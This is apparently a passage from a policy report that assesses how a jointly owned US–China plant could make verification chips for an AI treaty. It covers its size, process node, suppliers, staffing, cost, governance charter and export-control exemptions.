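Sanctions on Iranian banks then made it very difficult for Iran to transfer the money. Iran wanted to pay, and no other member had voted to exclude it, but foreign banks blocked the payment because they feared American penalties. A later list of SESAME's capital funders in Nuclear Engineering International includes Israel, Jordan and Turkey but not Iran.

SESAME coped by spending little and finding other donors. It used parts of a retired German synchrotron, the EU paid for new magnets through CERN, and Italy also gave money. It opened two years behind its 2012 schedule, with fewer experimental stations than planned. Members also fell behind on payments for ordinary reasons. Pakistan suspended its payments after the 2010 floods, according to Scientific American's *Synchrotron project weathers Middle-East storm*.

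A chip plant cannot leave out half its machines the way a research centre can open with two experimental stations instead of four. If the United States and China each paid half the budget and sanctions blocked the Chinese half, the plant would need another source of money within months. Having the United States cover the gap would be awkward, because China might then suspect that the plant had become American in practice.

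### Which lessons survive the difference in purpose?

ITER, CERN and SESAME publish their research, and their members benefit only if the machines work. A company that makes a faulty magnet for ITER gains nothing from the fault, so it has good reason to help find and fix it. But a government could gain a great deal from a fault in a verification chip if only its own intelligence service knew about it.

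This makes contributions in kind a much bigger risk at a chip plant. If the United States gave the plant its etching machines and China gave it the test equipment, each would rely on machines that its rival chose and could have altered. Each government could also delay the plant by holding back a part, as any ITER member can. Cash contributions would let the plant choose its own suppliers, as CERN mostly does. It would still have to buy many of the same American and Japanese tools, but neither rival would choose which individual machines it received.

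Duplication, which was wasteful at ITER, could be valuable in a chip plant. The members that made superconducting cable for ITER sent samples to the same test facility in Switzerland, where engineers could compare them under the same conditions. A chip plant could buy microscopes and electrical testers from both sides and use both sets on the same wafers. An attacker would have to avoid detection by two sets of instruments, at least one of which came from the other side.

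Publication would offer less protection for a chip plant than it does for physics research. Other scientists can check CERN's published results and can often repeat a measurement in a second experiment. A chip plant could publish its designs and many of its records, but it would have to keep its signing keys and the inspectors' sampling plans secret.

ITER's unanimity rule would also have different effects at a chip plant. A member that blocks a decision at ITER delays its own research as well as everyone else's, but a government that wanted to escape monitoring would welcome a deadlock at the plant, particularly if the other side's data centres already had their chips. ITER's members have tolerated delays of far more than two years, but even a two-year delay could matter a great deal in an AI treaty.

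The lack of an expulsion clause is easier to defend. A plant that excluded China or the United States would no longer make chips that both could trust, so the power to expel either would be of little use. But a government caught tampering would keep its seat and its inspectors, so the other members would need a way to reject the suspect chips without expelling that government.

Russia's case is encouraging but limited evidence that joint ownership can last, because Russia wanted to stay in ITER and the EU wanted the parts, so neither had much to gain from a break. The United States and China have also remained members throughout their dispute over chips, but fusion has not been central to that dispute, and neither has tried to use ITER to pressure the other.

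A verification plant might avoid some of ITER's worst delays because its members would have less to gain from making the parts. ITER's members fought for contracts so that their companies could learn to build fusion reactors. A 65-nanometre production line uses technology that American and Chinese companies have had for about 20 years, so few of them would learn much from supplying it.

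## What would an internationally owned plant need?

A plant that made ten million simple verification chips a year would be very small for a chip fab. It would process about 900 wafers a month, which a big foundry company can do in under an hour and a half. It would still need around 100 machines, most of them from American, Japanese and Dutch companies, and several hundred trained people. Building it on an empty site would probably cost between $500 million and $1.5 billion and take three or four years. Buying an old fab, or having inspectors follow batches through a commercial one, would be faster and cheaper, but inspectors would have to accept more without checking it.

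### How big would the plant be?

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chips needed | 10 million a year | Assumption |
| Chip area | 25 square millimetres | Assumption, for a 65-nanometre design |
| Wafer diameter | 200 millimetres | Assumption |
| Share of chips that work | 80% | Assumption |
| Chips per wafer | About 1,170, of which 935 work | Calculated |
| Wafers needed | About 10,700 a year, or 900 a month | Calculated |

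For a wafer of diameter *d* and chips of area *A*, the number of whole chips is roughly:

π*d*²/(4*A*) − π*d*/√(2*A*)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the chip's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete chips around the edge. Here that gives 1,257 − 89, or about 1,170 chips.

Ten million verification chips would be about enough to put one beside every accelerator added in a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, and Epoch AI's *AI chip production* finds that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Another year at that rate would add about 35 million H100 equivalents, or roughly ten million accelerators if each did the work of three or four H100s. Demand could triple with a further year of the same growth, but the plant would still need only about 3,000 wafers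 a month.

Commercial fabs are much larger than the treaty would need. Hua Hong Semiconductor's *Reports 2025 Fourth Quarter Results* (2026) gives the Chinese foundry's capacity as 486,000 wafers a month, counted as 200-millimetre wafers. Its fabs could process the treaty's annual order in about 16 hours, and SilTerra in Malaysia would need about eight days. The working plant closest in size is India's state fab at Mohali, which Machinist put at 700 wafers a month before its upgrade.

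Hua Hong's revenue averaged about $440 per wafer in that quarter. At that price, a working verification chip would cost about 47 cents before packaging and testing. The average includes many wafers with coarser features, so a 65-nanometre wafer would cost more. *ZTEE*, an essay on trustworthy chip supply chains by the cryptography research group Flashbots, notes that wafer prices used to fall to around $3,000 as a process matured. If that price is for a 300-millimetre wafer with about 2,150 working chips, each chip would cost about $1.40.

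A dedicated plant would cost far more per chip. If the buildings and machines cost $600 million, spread over ten years, and the plant spends $40 million a year on staff and another $40 million on materials, power, parts and repairs, the total is $140 million a year, or $14 a chip. That is 10 to 30 times the commercial price, but only about 0.05% of the price of a $30,000 accelerator. Aarne and Petrie think even a 10% overhead would not rule out their proposal.

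Most of the machines would be idle much of the time. If each wafer needs 30 rounds of printing and one lithography machine can print 100 wafers an hour, 900 wafers would take 270 of the 720 hours in a month. The plant could use the spare time for commercial orders, but an extra 2,000 wafers a month would bring in only about $11 million a year at Hua Hong's average price, a poor return for letting in other companies' designs and secrets.

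Low volume would also make problems harder to diagnose. The plant would begin processing little more than one 25-wafer carrier a day, so engineers would have few results to help them tell a fault from normal variation. Inspectors would have the same trouble telling a fault from tampering.

### Which process should it run?

This table compares three process generations for the same simple design, again scaling its area with the square of the node length. Connections and analogue circuits shrink less than this, so a real 28-nanometre chip would need more wafers than the table shows.

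| | 180–130 nm | 65–40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers a month for ten million chips | 7,900 to 3,900 (200 mm) | 900 at 65 nm (200 mm) | About 70 (300 mm) |
| Area of 2 megabytes of working memory | About 80 to 40 mm² | About 9 to 5 mm² | About 2 mm² |
| Storing keys and software | Flash memory works | Flash memory works | Needs a newer type of memory |
| Lithography | Older dry machines | Dry at 65 nm, usually immersion at 40 nm | Immersion |
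| Inspection | Easiest | Good results in published tests | Harder, with some missed changes |

Signing evidence does not require a fast chip. The datasheet for Earl Grey, the OpenTitan project's open security chip, lists a 100-megahertz processor, and a 130-nanometre process can reach roughly that speed. Recording traffic is more demanding. A simple circuit for SHA-256, a common hash function, processes 64 bytes in about 64 clock cycles, or about 0.8 gigabits a second at 100 megahertz. A single link in a modern AI data centre can carry 400 gigabits a second or more. Designers can put many hashing circuits on one chip, but each input circuit on a 65-nanometre chip typically receives only about 10 gigabits a second.

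A network tap would therefore probably need a faster, newer chip to receive the traffic and pass a sample to the security chip. Inspectors would have to make sure that nobody could use the faster chip to hide traffic from the security chip. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* similarly recommends separating high-performance hardware from minimal trusted parts that hash and compare information and control its release. In that design, each side trusts its own parts and no chip has to be trusted by both, which would remove much of the need for an international plant.

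Memory is a stronger argument against the oldest processes. *Baochip-1x*, by the hardware designer bunnie, describes a mostly open security chip made on TSMC's 22-nanometre process, with 2 megabytes of working memory and 4 megabytes of permanent storage on a piece of silicon about 4 millimetres on a side. At 130 nanometres, the working memory alone would be bigger than the whole 25-square-millimetre verification chip. Many security chips need less memory, but their needs are growing. lowRISC's *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC* (2026) explains that cryptography designed to resist quantum computers needs larger memories and faster accelerators. Moving the project's next chip to a different process node will help keep it about the same size.

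Processes that are neither very old nor very new are better suited to permanent storage. Flash memory has not scaled below 40 nanometres, according to bunnie, so the 22-nanometre chip uses resistive memory, a newer type. Hua Hong reported rising demand for smart-card chips made at 90 and 95 nanometres, which suggests these processes still suit security products.

Flashbots recommends combining two ways of creating signing keys inside the chip, so that factory staff can't copy them. A random-number generator can create one key after delivery, when fewer people have access to the chip. Another circuit can derive a second key from tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can reproduce. An attacker would have to compromise both keys. But the plant would still need to prove that it had not weakened the source of randomness, and Flashbots considers small changes to it among the hardest to detect.

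Smaller features make a chip harder to inspect, but they also make it harder for a data centre's operator to probe the chip and steal its key. Bunnie has developed a partial answer to the inspection problem, which is to take infrared images through the back of the chip. This leaves the chip working, and the images show where transistors are missing but not how the wires connect the transistors. Flashbots estimates that a Trojan that waits for a particular 64-bit value needs more than 400 transistors, which may be enough for this method to find, though it could miss smaller changes.

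Inspectors could use infrared imaging to check every chip for large alterations, and electron microscopes to look for small ones in a sample of chips, which would be destroyed in the process. Infrared imaging requires the back of the chip to be exposed, so it would have to be done before the plant covers the back with a tamper-detecting mesh. Flashbots worries that a later inspector could check only the mesh and not the chip beneath it. The plant could reduce this problem by having inspectors from both sides of the treaty watch the imaging and then the sealing.

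An older process also makes it easier to publish the full layout. Flashbots says SkyWater's 130-nanometre process is the most advanced with an open design kit. In an earlier article, bunnie describes a partnership that supports open designs at 90 to 180 nanometres. An international plant with no competitors could publish its design kit at any node if the company licensing the process to it agreed.

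A process between 90 and 65 nanometres would be the best choice for a first plant. It would fit enough memory on the chip, support flash and avoid immersion lithography. Few 200-millimetre lines go below 90 nanometres, so the members would have to choose between a 90-nanometre plant processing about 1,800 200-millimetre wafers a month and a 65-nanometre plant processing about 390 300-millimetre wafers a month. More used machines are available for 200-millimetre wafers, but those for 300-millimetre wafers are newer and have better vendor support.

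A 28-nanometre plant would be hard to justify for simple chips. Flashbots says that a chip can cost 20 times as much to make at 130 nanometres as at 28, roughly the ratio of the chip's areas at the two sizes. That saving matters to a company selling billions of chips. A treaty plant would save a few million dollars on wafers but spend far more on machines, which would process about three wafer carriers a month. A guarantee processor could still need 28 nanometres for speed.

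### The machines and who makes them

| Step | Main suppliers | Other sources | Chinese makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography: prints the pattern | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon and Canon (Japan) | Used machines | SMEE |
| Coating: applies and develops the light-sensitive film | Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Screen (Japan) | Kingsemi |
| Deposition: adds thin layers | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US) | Tokyo Electron and Kokusai (Japan), ASM International (Netherlands) | Naura, Piotech |
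| Etching: removes unwanted material | Lam Research and Applied Materials (US) | Tokyo Electron and Hitachi High-Tech (Japan) | AMEC, Naura |
| Implantation: fires charged atoms into the silicon | Applied Materials and Axcelis (US) | Sumitomo Heavy Industries and Nissin (Japan) | Kingstone |
| Cleaning: removes particles and residues | Screen and Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Lam Research (US), SEMES (South Korea) | ACM Research Shanghai, Naura |
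| Polishing: flattens each layer | Applied Materials (US), Ebara (Japan) | Used machines | Hwatsing |
| Measurement: finds defects and checks dimensions | KLA (US) | Hitachi High-Tech (Japan), Nova and Camtek (Israel) | Skyverse, Jingce |
| Final testing: checks electrical behaviour | Advantest (Japan), Teradyne (US) | Used machines | Several, mostly for simpler chips |

Every step has at least one supplier outside the United States, so a determined buyer could avoid American brands, but US law would still apply. KLA's measurement equipment would be the hardest to replace, because its machines and software help engineers find out why chips fail. Chinese suppliers are weakest in lithography. SMEE has offered machines rated for about 90 nanometres, but Chinese fabs still rely heavily on ASML, Nikon and Canon.

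The plant could use its idle capacity to protect against a supply cutoff. It could install one set of machines that relied mainly on American and allied suppliers and another that relied as far as possible on Chinese ones. Either set could make 900 wafers a month, so production might continue if one government cut off spare parts. This is the most promising way to meet the supply condition without a large stockpile of chips, at least if Chinese lithography machines proved reliable enough.

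Having two sets of machines would roughly double the cost of equipment, and engineers would have to develop and maintain a separate recipe for each set. Chips from the two sets could also differ slightly, so inspectors might have to keep two kinds of reference chip. The United States has put some Chinese toolmakers, including Naura and SMEE, on the Entity List. The listing doesn't prohibit a foreign fab from buying their machines, but it can make it harder for the toolmakers to get American components.

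Used machines would reduce the cost, but 2026 is a bad time to look for them. AI servers need large numbers of power-control chips, which older fabs make. Jo (2026), in *AI power chip boom revives 8-inch fabs*, reports that South Korea's two foundries for 200-millimetre wafers are adding capacity. TSMC and Samsung are cutting their 200-millimetre output, according to the Chinese financial news report *多家晶圆代工厂，酝酿涨价* (财联社, 2026). TSMC and Samsung might sell some machines, but the expanding foundries would probably bid for them too.

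A used machine's control computer might still run decade-old software that has known weaknesses and no longer gets updates from the vendor. Replacing the computer would be safer but would require retesting the machine's whole process.

### Masks, software and materials

A 65-nanometre chip needs about 30 masks, which the plant could order from Photronics in the United States or from Toppan or DNP in Japan. A set would probably cost up to about a million dollars. Masks for newer nodes are much more expensive. In the online discussion *Baochip-1x*, bunnie says that a 22-nanometre set costs several million dollars and that completing a design, including software and staff, usually costs tens of millions. The plant should have its own mask-inspection machine even if it buys its masks.

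Bunnie avoided most of the cost of making a 22-nanometre chip by adding processor cores to spare space on one that another company, Crossbar, was already developing. The same silicon can work as either company's product, depending on which processor is switched on. Treaty verification chips should not share silicon to save money, because inspectors would have to prove that the unused processor could never be switched on, and an attacker could hide malicious changes in the extra circuits.

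Chip designers mostly depend on software from Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, which is based in the United States but German-owned. According to Flashbots, licences cost hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars a year. In May 2025 the United States told all three companies that they needed export licences to sell certain software to China, then withdrew the requirement about six weeks later. Empyrean of China and several open-source projects offer alternatives. A treaty plant could keep using its existing software after a cutoff, since it would rarely change the design, but fixing a newly discovered flaw could be difficult.

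Silicon wafers would be the easiest material to secure. Shin-Etsu and Sumco of Japan lead the market, and companies in Taiwan, Germany, South Korea and China also make them. The plant could store several years' supply in one warehouse.

Photoresist, the light-sensitive film that lithography machines expose, is harder to store because it usually expires within about a year. The plant would need only about 1,000 litres a year if each coating takes 3 millilitres, but it would have to keep getting fresh deliveries. Japanese companies dominate the market, but South Korean, American and Chinese companies also make resists for older processes. Engineers must test each new resist before using it in production.

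The plant would also need very pure gases and acids. Linde, Air Liquide and Air Products supply many of the gases worldwide, often from equipment next to the fab. In July 2019 Japan tightened export rules for three chipmaking materials bound for South Korea, including hydrogen fluoride, which fabs use for cleaning and etching. South Korean companies had to look for other sources at short notice. A treaty plant should approve at least two suppliers in different countries for each of these materials before it opens.

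### Who would work there?

A fab normally runs day and night, so each post takes about five people to fill. These staff numbers are rough estimates for a plant processing 900 wafers a month. They include packaging and testing but not the two sides' inspectors.

| Role | Staff | Training for a new recruit |
|---|---|---|
| Operators and shift supervisors | 60 | 2 to 6 months |
| Machine technicians and engineers | 80 | 6 to 18 months, partly with vendors |
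| Process engineers | 45 | 2 to 5 years after a degree |
| Measurement and fault analysis | 25 | 1 to 3 years |
| Water, air, gas and power | 30 | 6 to 12 months |
| Packaging, testing and key handling | 50 | 3 to 12 months |
| Computers and network security | 20 | 6 to 12 months |
| Management, purchasing, quality and safety | 30 | Mostly experienced recruits |
| Guards and tracking of wafers | 40 | 1 to 3 months |
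| **Total** | **380** | |

Job figures from real plants suggest that the total is plausible. VSMC expected to create about 1,500 jobs at its far larger fab in Singapore. The British defence ministry's purchase of a small chip plant in northern England was expected to save 100 skilled jobs, according to Evertiq's *UK buys chip factory for $27 million to secure military supply*.

New employees would probably have to train in another company's fab. Before opening its first plant in Arizona, TSMC sent hundreds of American engineers to Taiwan, many for a year or more. It still delayed production from 2024 to 2025, partly because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the machines. A treaty organisation could start training its engineers while builders prepared the site, but the company that trained them would learn who would run the most sensitive machines.

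Governments could interfere with recruitment too. The United States already restricts some of its citizens' work on Chinese chipmaking. Taiwan has made it a serious crime to pass its most important technology to China. The chipmaking processes covered by that law are much newer than 65 nanometres, but an engineer who had worked on both newer and older processes might not want to take the risk. China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, so American inspectors would worry even about Chinese engineers who had no secret ties to the state when they were hired. Chinese inspectors could have similar worries about Western engineers, because the CIA and BND placed an adviser inside the Swiss encryption company Crypto AG.

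An older process would make hiring easier, because engineers who have experience with one live in many countries, including some in Europe and Southeast Asia. Some are close to retirement, when a few years at an international plant might appeal to them. But their families and pensions would usually remain at home, so their governments could still put pressure on them. Excluding every American and Chinese engineer would not solve this problem, and would leave the United States and China with fewer people who understood what they were inspecting.

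### Building a new plant

Bosch's fab in Dresden, which cost about €1 billion, is one of the better guides to the cost of a new plant. Construction began in 2018 and production in July 2021. The fab uses 300-millimetre wafers and started at 65 nanometres, and Bosch planned up to 700 jobs there. A treaty plant would need less equipment but would not be proportionally cheaper, because even a plant making ten wafers a day needs clean air, pure water and a machine for every step.

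India's upgrade at Mohali is closer in size. The $505 million project is set to run for three years, according to The Tribune's *Centre to spend Rs 4,500 crore to modernise Mohali's Semi-Conductor Laboratory*. Machinist reports that an earlier tender covered replacing old machines, licensing new processes and up to eight years of maintenance. Outlook Business reports that at least 12 companies bid for the work, so a treaty organisation could probably find contractors for a plant of this size.

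Larger new fabs take about as long to build but cost much more. VSMC needed about two years to build its $7.8 billion plant in Singapore. Hua Hong expected to spend $1.3–1.5 billion on its Fab9A in Wuxi in 2026 alone, according to Quartr's *Hua Hong Semiconductor (1347) Q3 2025 earnings summary*. So $500 million to $1.5 billion is a reasonable estimate for a small plant, but international ownership could easily add delays like ITER's.

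### Buying an old fab

The British government took the cheaper route in 2024, paying an estimated £20 million for a plant at Newton Aycliffe that makes gallium arsenide chips for fighter jets and other military equipment. Silicon UK's *Government Nationalises One Of UK’s Last Semiconductor Factories* reports that the previous owner, the American company Coherent, had warned that the site was at risk. The plant had lost commercial contracts and could not easily survive without them.

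Clarke reports in *UK's Octric Semiconductor to get £200 million boost* that the government planned to put £200 million into the plant over ten years, including the £20 million it had paid to buy it. The government was also open to sharing ownership with other investors. The plant cannot make ordinary silicon logic without new equipment, but its budget shows why treaty members should not judge the cost of an old fab by its sale price. SilTerra's low sale price in 2021 could also understate the total cost.

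Prices have probably risen since then. 丰 (2026) reports in *晶圆代工业，集体涨涨涨* that several foundries specialising in older processes have raised prices by 10–45% in 2026. An owner with full order books has less reason to sell, and existing customers might need a year or two to move their products elsewhere. If the members found a suitable silicon fab, they could expect to refit it in one to three years.

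### A sealed line inside a commercial fab

A commercial fab could start much sooner because it already has machines and staff. In Germany, the Fraunhofer research institutes developed a security chip based on OpenTitan's open design, and GlobalFoundries made it in Dresden on a 22-nanometre process. Fraunhofer IIS's *Transparent, customizable, post-quantum secure, and CRA-compliant* says variants are possible in small and medium quantities. One of the institutes can examine the finished chip with infrared and electron microscopes.

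The time from design to finished product varies widely. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) describes seven years of work before the first OpenTitan chips, made by the Taiwanese company Nuvoton, appeared in laptops on sale to the public. *TROPIC01 The Future Proof Secure Element Now in Full Production* (2025) reports that the Czech company Tropic Square took six months to go from engineering samples to volume production. If a treaty's members adapted an existing design, they might have chips in one or two years, spending most of that time agreeing on the changes and testing samples.

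A fully sealed line, with its own room and machines inside the fab, would cost almost as much as a small plant. It would be cheaper to run the treaty's wafers through shared machines while inspectors check the settings and seal the carriers between steps.

American defence companies have considered a similar compromise. A working group of the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) studied ways to establish trust in commercial fabs and recommended a new review process to approve them for selected military chips. This is a useful precedent for relying on checks instead of a dedicated factory, but it is weaker support for doing so under a treaty, where the checks would also have to satisfy China.

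The shortage of older capacity could last for years. *Mature-node chip scramble may persist through 2028* (Liu, 2026) reports that chip designers and industry sources expect it to outlast the shortage after the COVID-19 pandemic. The treaty could afford higher prices, since its wafers would cost only $5–15 million a year even at commercial rates. It could also compensate the fab for disruption. If inspections cut output by 1% at a fab processing 40,000 wafers a month, the fab would lose about $2 million a year in sales at Hua Hong's average price. Persuading the fab's other customers to accept the inspectors would be harder than paying the fab.

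### Research lines and miniature fabs

A research line offers expert staff and machines without the pressure of commercial orders. It could make the first few hundred wafers, test the inspection methods and produce reference chips, but its processes change too often for it to become the permanent supplier. Research lines can also be expensive. The European Union's FAMES project, led by CEA-Leti in Grenoble, has a budget of about €830 million, though it is developing much newer technology than a verification chip needs.

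Japan's Minimal Fab uses chipmaking machines about 30 centimetres wide. Each processes one wafer about half an inch across inside a sealed system, so the building does not need a conventional cleanroom. Inspectors could watch every machine from one room. But its processes work at around 500 nanometres or coarser. At that size, the 25-square-millimetre design would cover nearly 1,500 square millimetres, while the whole wafer has an area of only about 125 square millimetres. Minimal Fab therefore could not make this chip, though it might make a simple sensor or comparison circuit.

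Electron-beam writing can produce much finer features. A beam draws the pattern directly on the wafer from a computer file, so the plant does not need masks and can change a design quickly, but the process is slow. The Dutch company Mapper tried to speed it up by using thousands of beams in one machine, aiming for about one wafer an hour in an early version. Mapper went bankrupt in 2018, and ASML bought its technology. At one wafer an hour for each layer, writing all 30 layers on 10,700 wafers would take about 40 machines running almost constantly.

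Direct writing would also make a targeted attack easier. A mask prints the same pattern each time, so inspectors who take apart a few chips learn something about the rest. Someone who controlled an electron beam could alter a single chip by briefly changing the pattern file. Direct writing would be more useful for making a few prototypes, which inspectors could then compare with chips from the main production line.

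### How the routes compare

| Route | Likely cost | Time to first chips | Inspectors' control |
|---|---|---|---|
| New plant | $500 million to $1.5 billion | 3 to 4 years | Highest, from the foundations onwards |
| Old fab | $100 million to $500 million with refitting | 1 to 3 years | High in future, but with an unsupervised past |
| Shared commercial line | Tens of millions of dollars a year with oversight | 1 to 2 years | Limited by other customers and the owner |
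| Research line | Tens of millions of dollars for early batches | 1 to 2 years | Moderate, with frequent changes and visitors |
| Minimal Fab or electron beam | Low for prototypes, impractical for ten million chips | Months for simple prototypes | High over a few machines, but weak evidence from samples |

These cost and time estimates all assume that the design is nearly ready and that the members agree on a site. If the members want to own the plant, an old fab is the best compromise. It costs less than a new one and already has people who know how to run it, and the inspectors could gradually replace the machines they trust least.

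While refitting their own plant, the members could get their first chips from shared commercial lines, preferably two in different countries, and store them. Moving production to their own plant would take some planning. Each process has its own design kit, so a chip laid out for one foundry usually needs a new layout and new masks at another, followed by a new round of inspections. The members could avoid most of that work by licensing the first foundry's process for their own plant, and they should negotiate the licence before placing the first order, while the foundry still wants their business.

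## What rules could keep such a plant neutral and running?

A good charter could stop the United States or China from controlling a jointly owned verification-chip plant, but it could not force either country to keep supplying it. Exemptions from export controls depend on domestic law, and a later government can withdraw them, so the plant would also need a large stock of finished chips, as well as spare parts and a second site in another country. Nobody has published a charter for such a plant, so the one below is a new draft based on how earlier institutions fared and on the closest published proposals.

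### From a neutral data centre to a neutral fab

Harack and colleagues propose protecting the data centre by putting it in a neutral location and having the Prover and the Verifier control the building jointly. In normal operation, nothing would go in or out unless both agreed. Because an attack on the site could expose secrets, each might also keep the right to wipe or destroy any device there that can hold data. The host could still seize the site by force, or restrict the people and equipment that reach it.

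The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* also lists neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together. It reports that experts disagree widely about using special hardware for verification between states. Optimists expect production at scale to take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think it is impossible.

Joint control of the doors would suit a fab, but it would be much more work, because both governments would have to check every delivery and every visiting engineer. Each government should be able to erase the signing keys but not destroy equipment. A fab that publishes its designs holds few other secrets that either government would need to erase quickly, and a government that wanted to escape monitoring could use a right to destroy equipment to stop production.

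Harack and colleagues think a neutral data centre would give its host little diplomatic power, especially if several countries had one. A fab would give its host more, because governments could move a test to another data centre much more quickly than they could move chip production. Harack and colleagues also suggest that states could place much of their AI computing in neutral data centres, which would discourage them from leaving the agreement because they would lose those machines. A fab would not discourage leaving in the same way, since a state that left would lose only its supply of chips for monitoring itself.

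Harack and colleagues take no position on whether an international institution is desirable. They say institutions are particularly valuable when three or more states have to follow complicated procedures together, and that members must see enough of an institution's work to trust it without exposing its secrets. The case for an institution is stronger for a fab than for a data centre. Two governments could probably run a small data centre through a joint committee, but a fab needs a legal owner that can employ hundreds of people, sign contracts with toolmakers and hold export licences.

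### The draft treaty's rules on chip production

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants governments to halt work towards AI that far exceeds human abilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out its draft treaty. The treaty does not include a new plant, but under Article VI inspectors would monitor the plants that already make AI chips and track each chip until it was installed in a declared data centre. Plants they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

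Sales of AI chips between members would normally get approval. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the agreement of both the United States and China, because a country could build up a chip industry and then leave the treaty. The two governments could also cap annual production.

The draft cites the 1987 INF Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of nuclear missiles, as a precedent for monitoring factories. For 13 years, the treaty's inspectors could monitor the gates of certain former missile plants and weigh or sometimes x-ray large vehicles as they left. Scher and colleagues accept that chips are harder to monitor because their function is difficult to tell from the outside.

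The draft relies at first on inspectors in data centres to check how chips are used, because Scher and colleagues think owners could get around the security in today's chips. They expect better on-chip mechanisms to take another two to five years to develop, and perhaps one or two more to fit to existing chips. A new neutral plant would take three or four years to build, so it might be ready in time for these mechanisms.

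Article VI would hardly affect a plant making simple verification chips at 65 nanometres, since the draft defines advanced chips as those made at 28 nanometres or below. Under the article, production stops when monitoring fails. That is cautious for AI chips, but the same principle would be dangerous for this plant, because stopping the supply of verification chips would weaken monitoring. The plant's rules should therefore keep it running when the two governments disagree.

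Article VII is more useful. A member must switch off its AI hardware if inspectors cannot confirm how it is being used. A chip treaty could similarly require every new accelerator to have either a verification chip or an inspector beside it. A government that cut off the plant would then limit its own data centres once the stored verification chips ran out.

### A charter, clause by clause

| Subject | Rule | Basis |
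|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The treaty organisation owns the plant, the masks and all undelivered chips | Construction |
| Money | The United States and China pay equal shares in cash, a year ahead | Construction, from the payment problems at SESAME |
| Voting | Four of five council members decide ordinary matters; designs, sites and oversight need both rivals | Construction; Scher and colleagues require consensus |
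| Director | Both rivals choose a national of neither, for a single six-year term | Adapted from Scher and colleagues |
| Staff | Equal numbers of Americans and Chinese, with mixed pairs for sensitive work | Construction |
| Inspection | Each side's observers can enter any room, read any record and choose chips to test | Extends Aarne and Petrie |
| Design changes | Both sides approve, after seeing a written reason for each choice | Aarne and Petrie, with deadlines added |
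| Deliveries | Each side gets chips in proportion to the accelerators it has declared | Construction |
| Halts | Either side can quarantine a batch, but stopping the whole line takes both | Construction |

The council would have five members: the United States, China, one other country nominated by each, and a chair chosen by the two nominees. Decisions would need four votes, so neither rival could block a repair alone or win with only its nominee and the chair. Under the 1953 Korean armistice, each side similarly nominated two neutral countries to supervise the truce, but the arrangement worked badly. The American-led command ended the inspections in the South in 1956, and in the 1990s North Korea forced out the Czechs and Poles, whom its own side had nominated, after their countries left the communist bloc. Each rival should therefore be able to replace its nominee.

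In MIRI's draft, a proposal fails if the United States and China disagree. That rule would be safe for a chip plant only if production continued during a deadlock, so the previous year's budget should carry over automatically. Appointments can also deadlock. The United States blocked new judges for the World Trade Organization's appeals body until, in December 2019, the body could no longer hear cases. To avoid this, the plant's director should stay in office until a successor takes over.

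Scher and colleagues would give their director-general a four-year term, renewable once, and let the council recall the director at any time. A single longer term would give the director less reason to please either rival government. Removal should require both governments to agree that the director had committed serious misconduct. In 2002 the United States persuaded members of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, to dismiss its head, José Bustani, less than two years after they had unanimously re-elected him. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

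Of about 380 staff, perhaps 40 could be American and 40 Chinese. The rest would come from the host and other countries, so the plant could keep working if either rival called its people home. Changing a machine's settings, handling masks or loading keys would require two people from different sides. The host would have to issue long-term visas in advance. Observers could study the toolmakers' secrets on site but not take copies away.

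Aarne and Petrie want designers to justify every choice, because a choice without a technical reason may hide a weakness. They would also give outside researchers randomly selected devices to attack. The charter could also give each side 90 days to object to a proposed design change, and keep the old design in production until both sides approved the new one.

The director-general in MIRI's proposal could make some urgent rule changes for 30 days without the council's approval. That is too short for changes to a chip's circuitry, because the first wafers with a new design might not be finished by then. The plant's director could use such a power to issue a software fix or hold back suspect chips, and could also shut down the line briefly for a fire or gas leak. Either rival could quarantine batches too, but would need the other council members' agreement to hold more than a tenth of a year's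 output, so that it could not stop deliveries one batch at a time.

### Exemptions from export controls

US law already exempts some international inspectors from export licensing. eCFR's *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes a licence exception for the IAEA's safeguards work, the OPCW's inspections and the International Space Station. Companies can send eligible equipment and software to the IAEA in Vienna without applying for a licence. The IAEA can then use them in any country if it keeps control of them and returns them when they are obsolete. The OPCW's version also covers technology for maintaining and repairing its equipment, and a chip plant would need such technology for its own machines.

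BIS could write a similar exception for the plant, but it could not simply copy the one for the IAEA, which excludes many encryption products and so might exclude verification chips. The regulation has another exception for civil intergovernmental organisations, but it applies only if all their members are "cooperating governments". According to eCFR, the United Nations and the World Bank do not qualify. A body with China as a member would not either.

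Even a licence exception written for the plant would not remove every restriction. BIS's *Part 740* refers exporters to separate rules for restricted users and uses, including the Huawei and supercomputer rules, which could apply to a simple chip bound for China. The exception would have to override those rules explicitly. Licence exceptions also do not lift the restrictions on work by US persons, so the plant's American engineers might need separate permission.

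The Dutch and Japanese governments could issue broad licences for machines and parts under their own laws, and China could do the same for rare-earth components. An EU licence for a large project can last four years, or sometimes longer, while China's general licences last up to three.

All these permissions can end early. According to BIS, US licence exceptions are "subject to revision, suspension, or revocation, in whole or in part, without notice". BIS can stop a shipment at any stage and order it off a ship in a foreign port.

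A standing export permission can be withdrawn, as happened to South Korean chip plants in China. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave Samsung and SK Hynix a waiver in October 2022 and extended it the next year, after working with the South Korean government to avoid disrupting the chip supply (Export Compliance Daily (2025)). A new administration called this a loophole, because no American-owned plant had the same privilege. BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed the companies from the list of validated end-users and gave them 120 days to get licences.

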